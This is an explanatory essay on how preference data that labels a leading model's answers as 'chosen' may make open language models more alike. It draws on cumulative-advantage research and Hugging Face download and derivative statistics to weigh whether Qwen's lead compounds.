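# Does preference data that favors leading models make open models more alike?

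## The question and the five claims behind it

An open language model is one whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds. Most developers finish such a model with preference training. They take two answers to the same prompt, mark one as better, and adjust the weights so that answers like the better one become more likely. A person or a rule decides which answer is better, and some rules are based only on which model wrote each answer. Under such rules, leading models may influence how competing models behave, and models from separate developers may become more alike.

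In July 2025 the company Hugging Face released SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, which is small for the field. The team needed preference data for the model's reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem before answering. In Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025), the team reports generating answers with two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and marking every answer from Qwen3-32B as "chosen" and every answer from Qwen3-0.6B, about a fiftieth of the size, as "rejected". Later that year the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, did the same with the same two models. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe pairing them over 200,000 prompts and count Qwen3-32B among the best open models of its size. Geng and Lambert (2026) write in *Research in the Wild* that SmolLM3 had "converged to a similar preference data setup".

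Both teams made ordinary choices. A 32-billion-weight model usually writes better answers than a tiny one, and Ettinger and colleagues say they had few models to pick from because few open models make their reasoning available. The case shows that both teams labeled answers as preferred or rejected according to which model wrote them, and that both used the same leading model. Neither team measured whether this made SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 more alike.

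### How developers train an open model

Open models vary in how much their developers release, and many developers publish only the final weights. Ettinger and colleagues reserve "fully open" for releases that also include the training data, the code and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The difference matters for tracing a model's habit back to its source. *Represented but misread* (2026) covers six base models from four developers, but it follows the changes stage by stage in only three of them because the others lacked a checkpoint for each stage.

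Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. SmolLM3 was pretrained on about 11 trillion tokens. The result, a base model, continues text fluently but is a poor assistant. Next comes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate good responses to prompts, both supplied by the developer. Preference training usually follows. Many recipes also include reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes as replacing the learned judge with a fixed rule, such as a program that checks a math answer. The order varies by developer.

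Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one labeled chosen and the other rejected. The label "chosen" means only that the answer was preferred to the other one. Both answers may be wrong, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, and a model can still learn from the pair. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) took a small Llama model that wrote about 6 bold section headings per answer and trained it on pairs in which the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected one had two. Afterwards it wrote 81 per answer. When they had the model imitate the three-heading answers instead, the count fell from about 6 to 4.4. Preference training moves a model in the direction of the difference between the two answers, and can move it well past the chosen one. So a model trained to prefer a leading model's answers will not necessarily become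 a copy of that model.

Developers use the pairs in two main ways. The older is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, break into three steps. The first is fine-tuning. In the second, the developer trains a separate reward model on the pairs to give chosen answers higher scores than rejected ones. In the third, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty discourages the model from moving too far from the reference model, which is the model as it was before preference training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference model's probabilities. In both methods,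 a larger penalty weight, written β, keeps the model closer to the reference model. SmolLM3 used a close variant of DPO.

A leading model's influence is easier to trace under DPO, where the model trains on the leader's actual words, than under RLHF, where the pairs act only through the reward model and the influence can pass through many steps. Amazon's Rufus-Air, for example, took 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons that Anthropic published in 2022, but trained on none of its answers or labels (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, *Rufus-Air*, 2026). All the scores came from an open reward model in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, which draws on public preference pairs from more than 40 sources, according to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025). Tracing whose preferences Rufus-Air inherited would mean going through all of those sources.

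### A test for labels that depend on standing

Reputation-derived preference data are preference pairs whose labels depend on the rank, size, name or popularity of the model that wrote or judged the answers. The test is whether a label changes when the two answers stay word for word the same but the identities or ranks of the models that wrote them are swapped. Every label in the SmolLM3 pairs would flip, because the rule was to prefer the 32B model's answer. The test also applies to judges. If a dataset settles disagreements by taking the higher-ranked judge's verdict, swapping the judges' ranks changes those labels.

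Blind labels from people who read the answers pass the test, because swapping the models' hidden names would not change the votes. On compar:IA, a public site run by the French government, a visitor types a prompt, reads two unsigned answers and votes. The site reveals the models' names only afterwards, partly to reduce brand bias (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, *compar:IA*, 2026). Some votes are less blind than others, though. According to *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), 19% of the site's decisive votes came from matchups that users had picked themselves. Those voters knew which two models were being compared, though not which had written which answer, and a regular user might well guess from the style.

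A label can fail the swap test and still be correct. Geng and colleagues, who use model size as a stand-in for quality, trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model to prefer its own answers over those of a 3-billion-weight Llama model. Its average benchmark score rose from 63.9 to 64.3, whereas training with the labels reversed lowered it from 63.9 to 63.2. These changes are small, but both are in the expected direction, so size evidently carried some information about quality. Geng and colleagues also acknowledge that the heuristic is noisy, since the smaller model sometimes writes the better answer. On those prompts the model learns to avoid the better answer, and the labeling error goes uncorrected because no judge reads the pair.

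Real datasets can combine labeling methods. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an Olmo 3 preference set with 125,000 pairs labeled by the size rule, 125,000 judged by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and 10,000 multi-turn pairs. The size-labeled pairs fail the swap test. The GPT-judged pairs pass if GPT-4.1 went by the text alone, though it could still favor answers like its own.

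### Three changes that are easy to confuse

People who worry about AI models "all becoming the same" may mean any of three things. The first is concentration of use, where most people use the same model. The second is a loss of within-model diversity, where one model's answers to the same prompt vary less than they did. The third is a loss of between-model diversity, where different models' answers to the same prompt differ less than they did.

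Three hypothetical models receive the prompt "What should I cook tonight?" At the start, each splits its suggestions evenly between two dishes: soup and curry for model A, salad and pasta for model B, and omelette and stew for model C. Each model has a third of the users. The steps below change one thing at a time.

| Situation | Share of users on the busiest model | Chance that two answers from one model differ | Chance that answers from two models differ |
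|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 33% | 50% | 100% |
| Most users move to A | 90% | 50% | 100% |
| A says only soup, B only salad, C only omelette | 33% | 0% | 100% |
| All three split between soup and curry | 33% | 50% | 50% |

Each change affects only one of the three columns. In the bottom row, two different models now disagree exactly as often as one model disagrees with itself, so a user who asks A and then B for a second opinion gains nothing over asking A twice. Testing each model separately would not reveal this, because each model's own answers still vary as much as before.

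Measurements on real models also show why the number of models is a poor guide to variety. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) wanted sets of candidate answers that reflected different human values, from religious and traditional to secular. Training on answers sampled independently from 21 models did little to steer a model toward any of those values. Asking a single model to write four deliberately diverse answers at once worked much better, although that model didn't produce such variety by default.

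### The claims, and what would refute them

The worry about leaders and their followers rests on five claims.

1. Standing compounds: a model that already ranks high or has many users gains more of both because of its lead. This is false if, among models of equal quality, the better-known one gains no faster than the others.

2. Standing enters the labels that open models train on. To refute this, the labels in those datasets would have to survive the swap test. The SmolLM3 pairs and many of the Olmo 3 pairs do not, so the live dispute is over how common such labels are, and whether popularity ever plays the part that size played there.

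3. Training on such labels narrows a model, so that its answers to a given prompt vary less. The claim fails if the variety survives training. It holds but loses its sting if a twin model, trained on the same answers with blind labels, narrows just as much, because then preference training is to blame and standing is not.

4. Separate models that train on the same leader's answers become more like each other. Against this would count a finding that the models differ as much after training as before, or that they converge no more than models trained on unrelated pairs.

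5. The likeness costs users minority behaviors (acceptable ways of answering that few models, samples or users favor) and makes many systems fail together. The claim is wrong if rare but acceptable answers still turn up among the available models as often as before, and if joint failures are no more frequent than a null model predicts, meaning a baseline for how often independent models would fail on the same input by coincidence.

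No published study appears to test all five claims together, and evidence for one does not establish the next. In the cooking example, all three models can narrow completely and still differ from one another as much as before. The claims can also be true for unrelated reasons. Two models might grow alike because they learned from the same web pages, without any influence from a leading model.

### How little of the human data is public

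Sorting out such causes would be easier if developers published the human judgments behind their models, but they mostly don't. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, though in *Lecture 8* Lambert says "very few" have. Both texts name NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the closest. Money is part of the reason. Lambert puts a smaller contract for human preference data at around $500,000, and vendors' default terms often forbid the buyer to release the data. Geng and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o's labels for Tülu 3, an earlier open model from the Allen Institute, cost about $10,000, while labeling by model size costs nothing once the answers exist.

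The amount of public human preference data is growing. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest HelpSteer set, which has 40,476 comparisons, each with three to five independent annotators. Zhang and colleagues released 233,319 comparisons from five countries. By February 2026 compar:IA had gathered more than 250,000 votes, though its terms bar anyone from training on the answers of proprietary models and some open ones. But a public dataset is of limited help in explaining a particular model unless the model's developer says it was used in training.

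Developers who disclose their preference data name the same few datasets. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) lists HelpSteer3, some newer human data, and part of a set of votes from the public comparison site Arena. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), also from NVIDIA, lists HelpSteer3 and part of the same Arena set. Both reward models started as a large Qwen3 model, so a leading model was involved even where people supplied the labels. Amazon's team considered Arena, HelpSteer3 and HH-RLHF for Rufus-Air. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), which compares human and machine-made preference data, also uses HelpSteer3 and HH-RLHF.

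This reuse could also explain why open models are alike, even if no preference labels were based on a model's reputation. A behavior that two models share may come from a leading model's answers, from the same 40,000 human comparisons, or from pretraining. For most released models, nobody outside the company that built them has the data to tell which.

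## Cumulative advantage: when a lead grows and when it only persists

Cumulative advantage, an idea much older than language models, means that having more of something now raises the chance of gaining more of it later. An open model could gain downloads this way, or developers who build on it. Whether a leading model pulls further ahead, keeps its lead or slowly loses it depends on how strongly past success affects the next choice, and on how good and how new the rivals are.

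### From scientific credit to growing networks

In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described how, when a famous researcher and an obscure one make the same discovery, colleagues tend to credit the famous one. He called this the Matthew effect, after the line in the Gospel of Matthew that those who already have will be given more. This resembles the swap test for preference labels, since the discovery stays the same and only the name differs. Merton relied heavily on interviews with Nobel laureates, which could show that scientists knew the pattern well but could not measure how large the effect was.

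Herbert Simon had already expressed a similar idea mathematically in 1955. He wanted to explain why so many quantities are skewed, with a few huge cities and many small ones, or a few words that make up much of any text. In his model, each word a writer adds has a small fixed probability of being new. Otherwise, the writer repeats an earlier word, with a probability proportional to how often it has already appeared. This rule produces a power law, in which each doubling of the number of appearances divides the number of words that appear that often by about the same factor.

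Derek de Solla Price applied the idea to scientific citations in 1976 and called it cumulative advantage. A new paper with no citations could never get one under a strictly proportional rule, so Price counted publication itself as a first citation. Simon and Price both showed that a simple rule could produce the skew, but that does not establish that writers or scientists actually follow the rule.

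*Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks* (1999) made the idea famous. In it, Barabási and Albert found that the number of links per item followed a power law in a network of 212,250 film actors, linked by shared films, and in another of 325,729 web pages. Their model adds one item at a time. Each new item links to a few existing ones, with a probability proportional to the number of links each already has, a rule they called preferential attachment. They then removed preferential attachment and growth in turn. When new items linked at random, the hugely popular items disappeared. When the number of items stayed fixed, links accumulated until every item was linked to every other.

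Barabási and Albert describe this as the rich getting richer. They write that an initial difference between two items will increase as the network grows, and in their model it does, but the ratio stays the same. An item's links grow with the square root of time, so the first item to join keeps about ten times as many links as the hundredth. When the network has 10,000 items, the two might have 100 links and 10. At a million items, they would have 1,000 and 100. The gap has grown from 90 to 900, but the first item's share of all links has fallen tenfold because so many other items have joined.

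### Why proportional feedback preserves a lead

The Pólya urn is an even simpler model of the process. An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another of the same color. If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the chance that the next ball is also red is 2/3. The same is true for blue, so the chance of a 3 to 1 split after two draws is 2/3. If a coin flip decided the color of each added ball, the chance would be 1/2.

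An urn can end up very lopsided even though the two colors started out equal. After 98 draws it holds 100 balls, and every number of red balls from 1 to 99 is equally likely, so in about one urn out of five, a single color has at least 90 balls.

Even so, a color that is ahead should not expect its share to rise. Take an urn with three red balls and one blue, where red has 75%. The next ball is red with a chance of 3/4, which lifts red's share to 4/5, and blue with a chance of 1/4, which lowers it to 3/5. Red's expected share is

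(3/4 × 4/5) + (1/4 × 3/5) = 15/20 = 75%.

The result is the same for any urn. Red gains balls faster than blue, but only fast enough to keep its share.

Each draw also matters less than the one before. In an urn with 300 red balls and 100 blue, the next ball changes red's share by less than 0.2 percentage points. The shares therefore settle at a level that depends mostly on the luck of the early draws. A color that leads 3 to 1 after two draws still ends up behind in one case out of eight.

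The claim that a model's standing compounds has a weaker and a stronger form. In the weaker form, a leading model gains more users than an equally good rival because it is ahead, but its share of users stays about the same. In the stronger form, its share keeps rising. Evidence for the weaker form is not enough to predict that one model will take over.

### Stronger and weaker feedback

A single exponent, α, can be used to distinguish a lead that grows from one that only persists. Suppose an item with k links or users has a chance of getting the next one that is proportional to k^α. For item i, this chance is k_i^α divided by the sum of k^α over all items. The urn is the case where α is 1. When α is 0, past success has no effect.

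Suppose two equally good products compete, and one has 80 users while the other has 20.

| α | Chance that the leader gets the next user | Leader's expected share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Falls toward half |
| 0.5 | 67% | Falls toward half |
| 1 | 80% | Stays at 80% |
| 2 | 94% | Rises, usually toward 100% |

When α is 0.5, the leader still wins two of every three new users, but its share falls. Someone who saw only that the leader was winning most new users might wrongly conclude that its share was growing.

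*Connectivity of Growing Random Networks* (Krapivsky, Redner and Leyvraz, 2000) analyzes networks in which each new item links to an existing one with probability proportional to that item's link count raised to the power α. When α is below 1, popular items exist but stay fairly small, and very popular ones are much rarer than a power law would predict. When α is exactly 1, link counts follow a power law. Above 1, a single item ends up linked to nearly all the others, and above 2, there is some chance that every new item links to the first one.

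The exponent α is hard to estimate from real data. Krapivsky and colleagues studied 783,339 scientific papers, the most cited of which had 8,904 citations. That maximum fits an α of about 0.86, but it also fits a variant of their model in which feedback becomes proportional for items with many links. They also found that values of α between roughly 0.8 and 1 give almost the same distribution for items with up to 1,000 links. Yet over a long enough period, whether a leader's advantage fades or lasts depends on whether α is 0.86 or 1.

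### Better rivals and newer rivals

These models treat all items as equally good, but papers and language models differ in quality. In 2001 Ginestra Bianconi and Albert-László Barabási added quality, which they called fitness. In their model, an item's chance of getting the next link is proportional to its fitness multiplied by its number of links, so a better latecomer can overtake an early leader.

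A fitter latecomer may take a long time to catch up, though. Suppose that one is 1.5 times as fit as its rivals, which are all equally fit. Its number of links grows with time to the power 0.75, while each rival's grows with the square root of time. If it joins the network tenth, it should catch up with the first item when the network has about 1,000 items, but if it joins hundredth, it should take until about a million. At 10,000 items, the latecomer would therefore be ahead in the first case and well behind in the second.

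Latecomers can catch up even when they are no better, because older items can lose their pull. Sergey Dorogovtsev and José Mendes modeled this in 2000 by letting each item's pull weaken with age. If the pull halves every six months, for example, a year-old item with 400 links attracts no more newcomers than a brand-new one with 100. They found that when pull weakens faster than in inverse proportion to age, the number of links per item no longer follows a power law. Developers replace language models within months, so aging probably matters more for models than for scientific papers, which people may cite for decades.

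### When people stay with a worse option

In 1989, the economist Brian Arthur modeled how a technology could win without being the best. Two kinds of buyers arrive in random order, one preferring technology A and the other B, and each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Suppose a buyer's preference is worth 10 points and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 point to its value. Once A is more than 10 adopters ahead, every later buyer will choose A, even those who prefer B. Arthur called this lock-in. Early luck can cause it, and the winner may be the technology that would have served people less well in the long run.

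In Arthur's model, popularity matters because it makes the product more useful. When popularity matters only because people copy each other, lock-in is less common than the theory might suggest. Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The marginal majority effect*, reanalyzed three experiments in which people chose between two options after learning something about earlier choices. In one, the experimenters gave the less appealing option a false lead of about 110 choices to 10 on each of seven questions, with 3,500 participants per question. The more appealing option finished ahead on all seven.

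In another of the experiments, participants saw a political statement and learned which US party's supporters agreed with it more, but not by how much. For 19 of the 20 statements, the party naturally less inclined to agree ended up agreeing more in at least one of eight separate groups.

Gelastopoulos and colleagues explain the contrast with two quantities. The first, d, is how much more often people choose the better option when both are equally popular. The second, M, is how much an option's chance of being chosen rises when it goes from just behind to just ahead. If people choose the worse option 45% of the time at a tie, d is 10 percentage points. If M is 20 points, people choose the worse option about 35% of the time when it is barely behind and 55% when it is barely ahead. A narrow lead can then sustain itself, and the theory gives the worse option at least a 13% chance of staying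 ahead for good.

Lock-in occurred for 28 of the 29 questions where M was larger than d, and for 5 of the 26 where it was not. Most of this analysis estimated M and checked the prediction on the same data, so the fit may look better than it would on new data. A check with separate data gave largely similar results. A ranked list of language models could produce the same kind of jump if readers notice which model is first and ignore how large its lead is.

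### Music Lab

The best-known experiment on cumulative advantage ran several copies of a small music market. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) recruited 14,341 participants, mostly from a website for teenagers. Participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them, and download the ones they liked. The researchers assigned a fifth of them to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. They divided the rest among eight "worlds", where participants also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

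The parallel worlds make the design useful because they show whether a song that was a hit in one world was also a hit in others, which nobody can test in ordinary life. The same songs were released in eight worlds, and the independent group's downloads served as a measure of quality.

Salganik and colleagues ran the study twice, with about 7,000 people each time. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, randomly ordered for each visitor. In the second, visitors to the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded songs at the top. The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs have equal shares and close to 1 when one song has nearly everything. In both experiments, all eight worlds were more unequal than the independent group, and the gap was wider in the second.

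Success also became harder to predict. A song's share of downloads differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the independent group, and this effect was again stronger in the second experiment. The best songs still rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

Because visitors entered the groups at random, the visible download counts must have caused the differences in the first experiment. The second experiment is harder to interpret because popular songs were at the top of the list, and people may click on whatever is at the top regardless of why it is there. The audiences also differed in sex. Salganik and colleagues report that 36% of participants were female in the first experiment and 74% in the second, though they doubt that this had much effect.

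According to the study's supplement, the Gini coefficients stayed fairly stable during each run as more people arrived, and the researchers doubted that more visitors would have changed the results much. This looks more like the urn, where luck creates a lead that then persists, than like a market where the leader ends up with the whole market.

In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), two of the researchers, Salganik and Watts, tested whether a false lead could last. They inverted the popularity ranking, so that new visitors saw the least popular songs listed as the most popular. In this experiment, which had 12,207 participants, the false popularity became real over time for most songs, but the very best songs eventually regained their popularity.

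### Small gifts of early success

Music Lab was an artificial market whose visitors had little at stake. Van de Rijt, Kang, Restivo and Patil (2014) instead gave out early success at random on four real websites. On the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, they chose 200 new, unfunded projects and donated to half of them. Of the projects they had helped, 70% later received money from someone else, compared with 39% of the others. On Epinions, a review site, reviews that the team had rated "very helpful" received 14.9 further positive ratings within two weeks, compared with 11.4 for similar reviews. Wikipedia editors who received an award from the team went on to receive more awards from fellow editors. Healy (2014) quotes the team's results at length in *success breeds success up to a point*.

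Larger gifts did not bring proportionally greater success. In a further Kickstarter test, 32% of projects with no donation from the team later attracted a donor. With one donation from the team, 74% did, and with four, 87% did. The difference between one donation and four was not statistically significant. Some flattening was inevitable because a percentage cannot exceed 100, but the pattern fits feedback that is weaker than proportional. Healy notes the team's conclusion that cumulative advantage might not, by itself, produce the extreme inequality often blamed on it.

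The fourth site, the petition platform Change.org, gave the weakest result. The team added a dozen signatures to each of 100 petitions, which then gained an average of 2.32 more, compared with 1.74 for petitions that received no added signatures. That difference could have been due to chance. In *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016) tried again with 400 petitions of their own, all about economic inequality in US states. Each started with 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures. Excluding signatures from people who signed several of the petitions, the petitions that started with 5 gained an average of 0.47 more, and those that started with 59 gained 0.81.

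This time the effect was statistically significant but tiny. It took about 150 initial signatures to produce one extra. The effect was no longer significant when the analysis included people who had signed several petitions.

The design leaves out an important way that success can lead to more success. Change.org promotes popular petitions on its front page, and van de Rijt and colleagues deliberately stayed below the numbers needed to appear there. They therefore measured only how people respond to a signature count once they are already looking at the petition. Signatures from friends, or a place on the front page, might matter much more. Similarly, a high position on a list may determine which open models developers find at all, even if a high download count may persuade few who have already found a model.

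### What a skewed distribution cannot show

If a few open models have most of the downloads, that doesn't show that success is compounding, because other processes also produce skewed distributions. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) notes that researchers often make this inference about networks, taking a power law as evidence of preferential attachment. Van de Rijt and colleagues point out that small differences in quality can lead to large differences in success. In the extreme case, every developer tests all the models privately and picks the best one, so a model that is better by 1% gets every user even though no developer has seen what the others chose.

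Even real preferential attachment does not require reputation. *Local network growth* (Vazquez, 2026) describes a rule in which a newcomer picks an existing item at random and then links to one of its neighbors. Items with many links are neighbors of many others, so newcomers reach them more often, even though the rule does not take popularity into account. Developers could do something similar if a team picked one earlier release at random and used whichever model wrote the preference answers for that release. The team would not consult a ranking, but a model's chance of being chosen would be exactly proportional to the number of earlier releases it had served. A model that had served ten would be ten times as likely to be chosen as a model that had served one.

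Researchers need an experiment like the random gifts on Kickstarter to show that a model's standing itself attracts users, or at least a comparison between models of equal quality and different popularity. Download counts from a single point in time cannot separate the effect of reputation from the effects of quality, age or copied recipes.

None of this work addresses whether competitors become more alike. The balls in the urn never change color, and in Music Lab, a song's success drew listeners away from other songs but didn't change how any of the 48 songs sounded. A leading model's success can make its rivals more like it only if its traits enter their training, and preference labels are one way that could happen.

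## Whether success compounds among open models

Nobody has run a version of the Music Lab experiment with language models, so the evidence on whether open models' success compounds comes from records of which models developers chose. Most of these records come from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. A few model families get most of the use there, but the leading family has changed twice since 2023.

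### Downloads, likes and derivatives

Researchers judge a model's popularity by counting its downloads, likes and derivatives. A download is a request for the model's files from a person or a program. A like is a click from a user who approves of the model or wants to find it again. A derivative is a model made from an existing one, for example by training it further on medical text or, with no extra training, by compressing it to run on a laptop.

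Downloads and likes can rank models very differently. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) summarizes a report that Hugging Face published in August 2026 on activity on its site since January. According to the summary, only one model was among both the 25 most downloaded and the 25 most liked. A small model that helps software compare texts, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months but only 5,156 likes.

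Programs account for many downloads, so download counts can overstate how much people use a model. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, give the example of vLLM, software for running language models, which automatically downloads a small, old Meta model during its routine tests. Download counts can also understate use. Lambert and Brand (2026) point out in *The ATOM Report* that a company can download a model once, copy it to its own servers and use it heavily without adding to the count.

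Preference data can also favor the less downloaded of two models. In SmolLM3's preference data, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones. By May 2026, Lambert and Brand counted 34 million downloads of Qwen3-32B and 108 million of Qwen3-0.6B. On those figures, choosing the more downloaded model's answers would have reversed every label.

Derivative counts miss this kind of influence. SmolLM3 learned from Qwen3's answers, but it isn't a derivative of Qwen3 because Hugging Face trained its weights from scratch.

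### Concentration fell until 2024, then rose

Longpre and colleagues applied two standard economic measures to the site's downloads. One is the Gini coefficient, which Salganik and colleagues used for songs. The other is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of competitors' squared market shares. If three developers have 50%, 30% and 20% of downloads, the HHI is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, compared with 1 for a monopoly.

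The HHI and the Gini coefficient can behave very differently on a site where anyone can upload a model. Suppose two models each have half of all downloads. The HHI is 0.5 and the Gini coefficient is 0. If another 98 models appear and nobody downloads them, the HHI stays at 0.5 but the Gini coefficient rises to 0.98. A high Gini coefficient may therefore mean only that people upload many models that nobody downloads. The same caution applies to the August report's finding that 1.5% of models account for 99.2% of downloads, because about 86% of the models on the site had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads.

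Several members of the Longpre team work at Hugging Face, and the study used the company's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025. The team counted at most one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 total downloads, which left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. To reduce automated traffic, the main analyses counted only downloads within a year of a model's creation. Some of these analyses also credited downloads of a derivative to the developer of the original model.

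Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads. Most popular models at the time classified text or images, or helped software search them, rather than generating text. Then Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, came out, and thousands of hobbyists began to publish their own versions. Developers outside the top 20 increased their share of downloads from about 20% to more than 50%. The HHI, a measure of market concentration, and the top ten's share both fell steeply, especially in early 2024. By 2025 the three American companies had only a marginal share.

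In 2025 concentration started to rise again. Qwen and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek together had 14% of downloads in the year to August 2025, which Longpre and colleagues describe as a possible new consolidation. Concentration was still far below its earlier level, when three companies had about half the market. The largest share that year, 16.4%, belonged to lmstudio-community, a group that repackages other developers' models to make them easier to run.

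These figures combine image, audio and language models, so part of the earlier fall reflects a change in what people wanted from open models. Google could have kept its lead in text classifiers and still lost overall share as a new market for image generators emerged. The fall in concentration is therefore weak evidence that leaders among language models lose their advantage.

In March, Hugging Face (2026) reported that the 200 most downloaded models account for 49.6% of all downloads. Longpre and colleagues report the same percentage for 2,875 models that were each among the top 200 in at least one week. The March figure probably comes from that larger group, in which case the top 200 models have a smaller share.

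### Qwen's lead in 2026

Lambert and Brand followed about 1,500 language models and left out image generators and search models. Concentration is much more obvious in their data. Qwen passed Meta's Llama in total downloads in September 2025, and by March 2026 it had 942 million downloads to Llama's 476 million. In February 2026 alone, Qwen had 153.6 million downloads, more than twice as many as the next eight major developers combined.

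The August report shows a wider gap. It puts 2026 downloads at about 2.045 billion for Qwen, 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta, according to *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), published by CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body. The press also reported a larger number, 3 billion. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, describes it as the total for the previous six months, but CCPIT describes it as Qwen's cumulative total across all platforms, which fits the Hugging Face figure better.

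Derivatives are a better sign of a developer's deliberate choice than downloads, since building on a model takes effort. The totals depend heavily on what counts as a derivative. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives in March 2026, or more than 200,000 if it included every model with a Qwen tag. In August the count was 151,448, according to a passage of the report quoted by Constellation Research, a technology advisory firm. That was 2.6 times Meta's total. By the end of November it was above 170,000, according to a Chinese news story, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026). Rai reports that Alibaba's own figure in August was more than 300,000.

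According to the same passage, Qwen gained roughly 180 to 210 derivatives a day throughout the first seven months of 2026. At that rate it would have started the year with about 110,000, so its total grew by more than a third while the daily number of new ones stayed within a narrow range. This looks more like the urn, where a leader keeps its share, than like a snowball. But a steady daily number could also mean a rising share if developers were building less on other models, and Qwen's share had risen before that. Lambert and Brand found that Qwen accounted for at least 40% of new derivatives of the models they followed from May 2025, and for 69% by February 2026.

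### From Mistral to Llama to Qwen

Qwen leads now, having displaced two earlier leaders. Mistral, a French company, released popular small models in late 2023. Meta's Llama 3 models took over in 2024, and Qwen followed. Lambert and Brand's figures for shares of new derivatives, which exclude the repackaged copies, show how completely the order changed.

| Model family | Highest monthly share of new derivatives | Share in February 2026 |
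|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 57% (December 2023) | 4% or less |
| Llama | 44% (August 2024) | 11% |
| Qwen | 69% (February 2026) | 69% |

In January 2024 Qwen's share was 1%. A color with 1% of the balls in the urn keeps about 1% on average, and its chance of ever reaching 69% is tiny. If developers had chosen what to build on mainly by past popularity, Qwen would have stayed a minor family, so something else must have been strong enough to overcome two large leads.

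In September 2025, the Qwen and Llama model families had almost the same number of total downloads, 325.4 million and 323.7 million. If new downloads depended only on total downloads, the two would have grown at about the same rate from then on. Over the next six months, Qwen gained about 617 million and Llama about 152 million, a ratio of four to one. Total downloads cannot explain that difference, but recent popularity might explain some of it, because Qwen was already growing faster when it caught up.

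Llama's decline was also less complete than it looks on some measures. OpenRouter is a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one account. Meta's share of the text that open models processed there fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, but the data cover only the ten most used open models each month, so "zero" means that no Llama model made the top ten. Among derivatives, Llama and Google's Gemma each kept a share of about 10%, even though Lambert and Brand note that the two had few new releases during the year. Switching models on OpenRouter takes little work, but a team that trains its own version of Llama may have tools, instructions and earlier results that assume Llama. That would help an older model keep its place even if its fame did not.

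Measured turnover depends partly on how researchers count downloads. Longpre and colleagues ignore downloads of models more than a year old, so no model could stay ahead through its own downloads for longer than that. The August report used raw counts, in which old models seem to lose little popularity. Thirteen of the 25 most downloaded models dated from 2022, and none from 2026, according to The AI Wire. Much of that persistence probably comes from programs that nobody has updated, so it is weak evidence of what developers would choose today.

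Likes show the opposite pattern. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, collected more than 13,000 likes in its first month, a record for the site. It had almost 19,000 after nearly three months, according to 凤凰网, so at least two thirds came in the first month. If likes had mainly attracted more likes, the later months should have been busier. Across the site, interest in a model usually peaks almost immediately and lasts about six weeks on average, according to the March report.

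A model family can still build a reputation while each of its models loses popularity. In *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*, Hugging Face notes that Qwen's influence was spread over many versions, with frequent updates from Alibaba. A developer who had a good experience with Qwen2.5 might try Qwen3 first. Qwen3 would then benefit from the earlier model's success, but counts for individual models would not show this.

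### Does compounding restart?

The changes of leader are consistent with cumulative advantage if the process starts again after each technical shift. Longpre and colleagues suggest a similar cycle, in which a new technology spreads use across many developers and use then concentrates around the leaders of the next wave. On this view, Mistral and Llama each had a growing advantage until the next technical shift made it worthless.

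The order of events fits this only loosely. The technology most associated with 2025 was reasoning models, which DeepSeek's R1 made famous that January. But Lambert and Brand date the start of Qwen's rise among derivatives to Qwen2.5, a better model of a familiar kind that came out in September 2024, so Llama was losing ground before the shift to reasoning models.

The idea is also hard to refute because almost any history would fit it. Growth in a leader's share counts as compounding, while a decline can be attributed to a technical shift. A fair test would define a shift in advance, then check whether leaders gain more between shifts than their quality would predict. With only three leaders in three years, there is little history to test.

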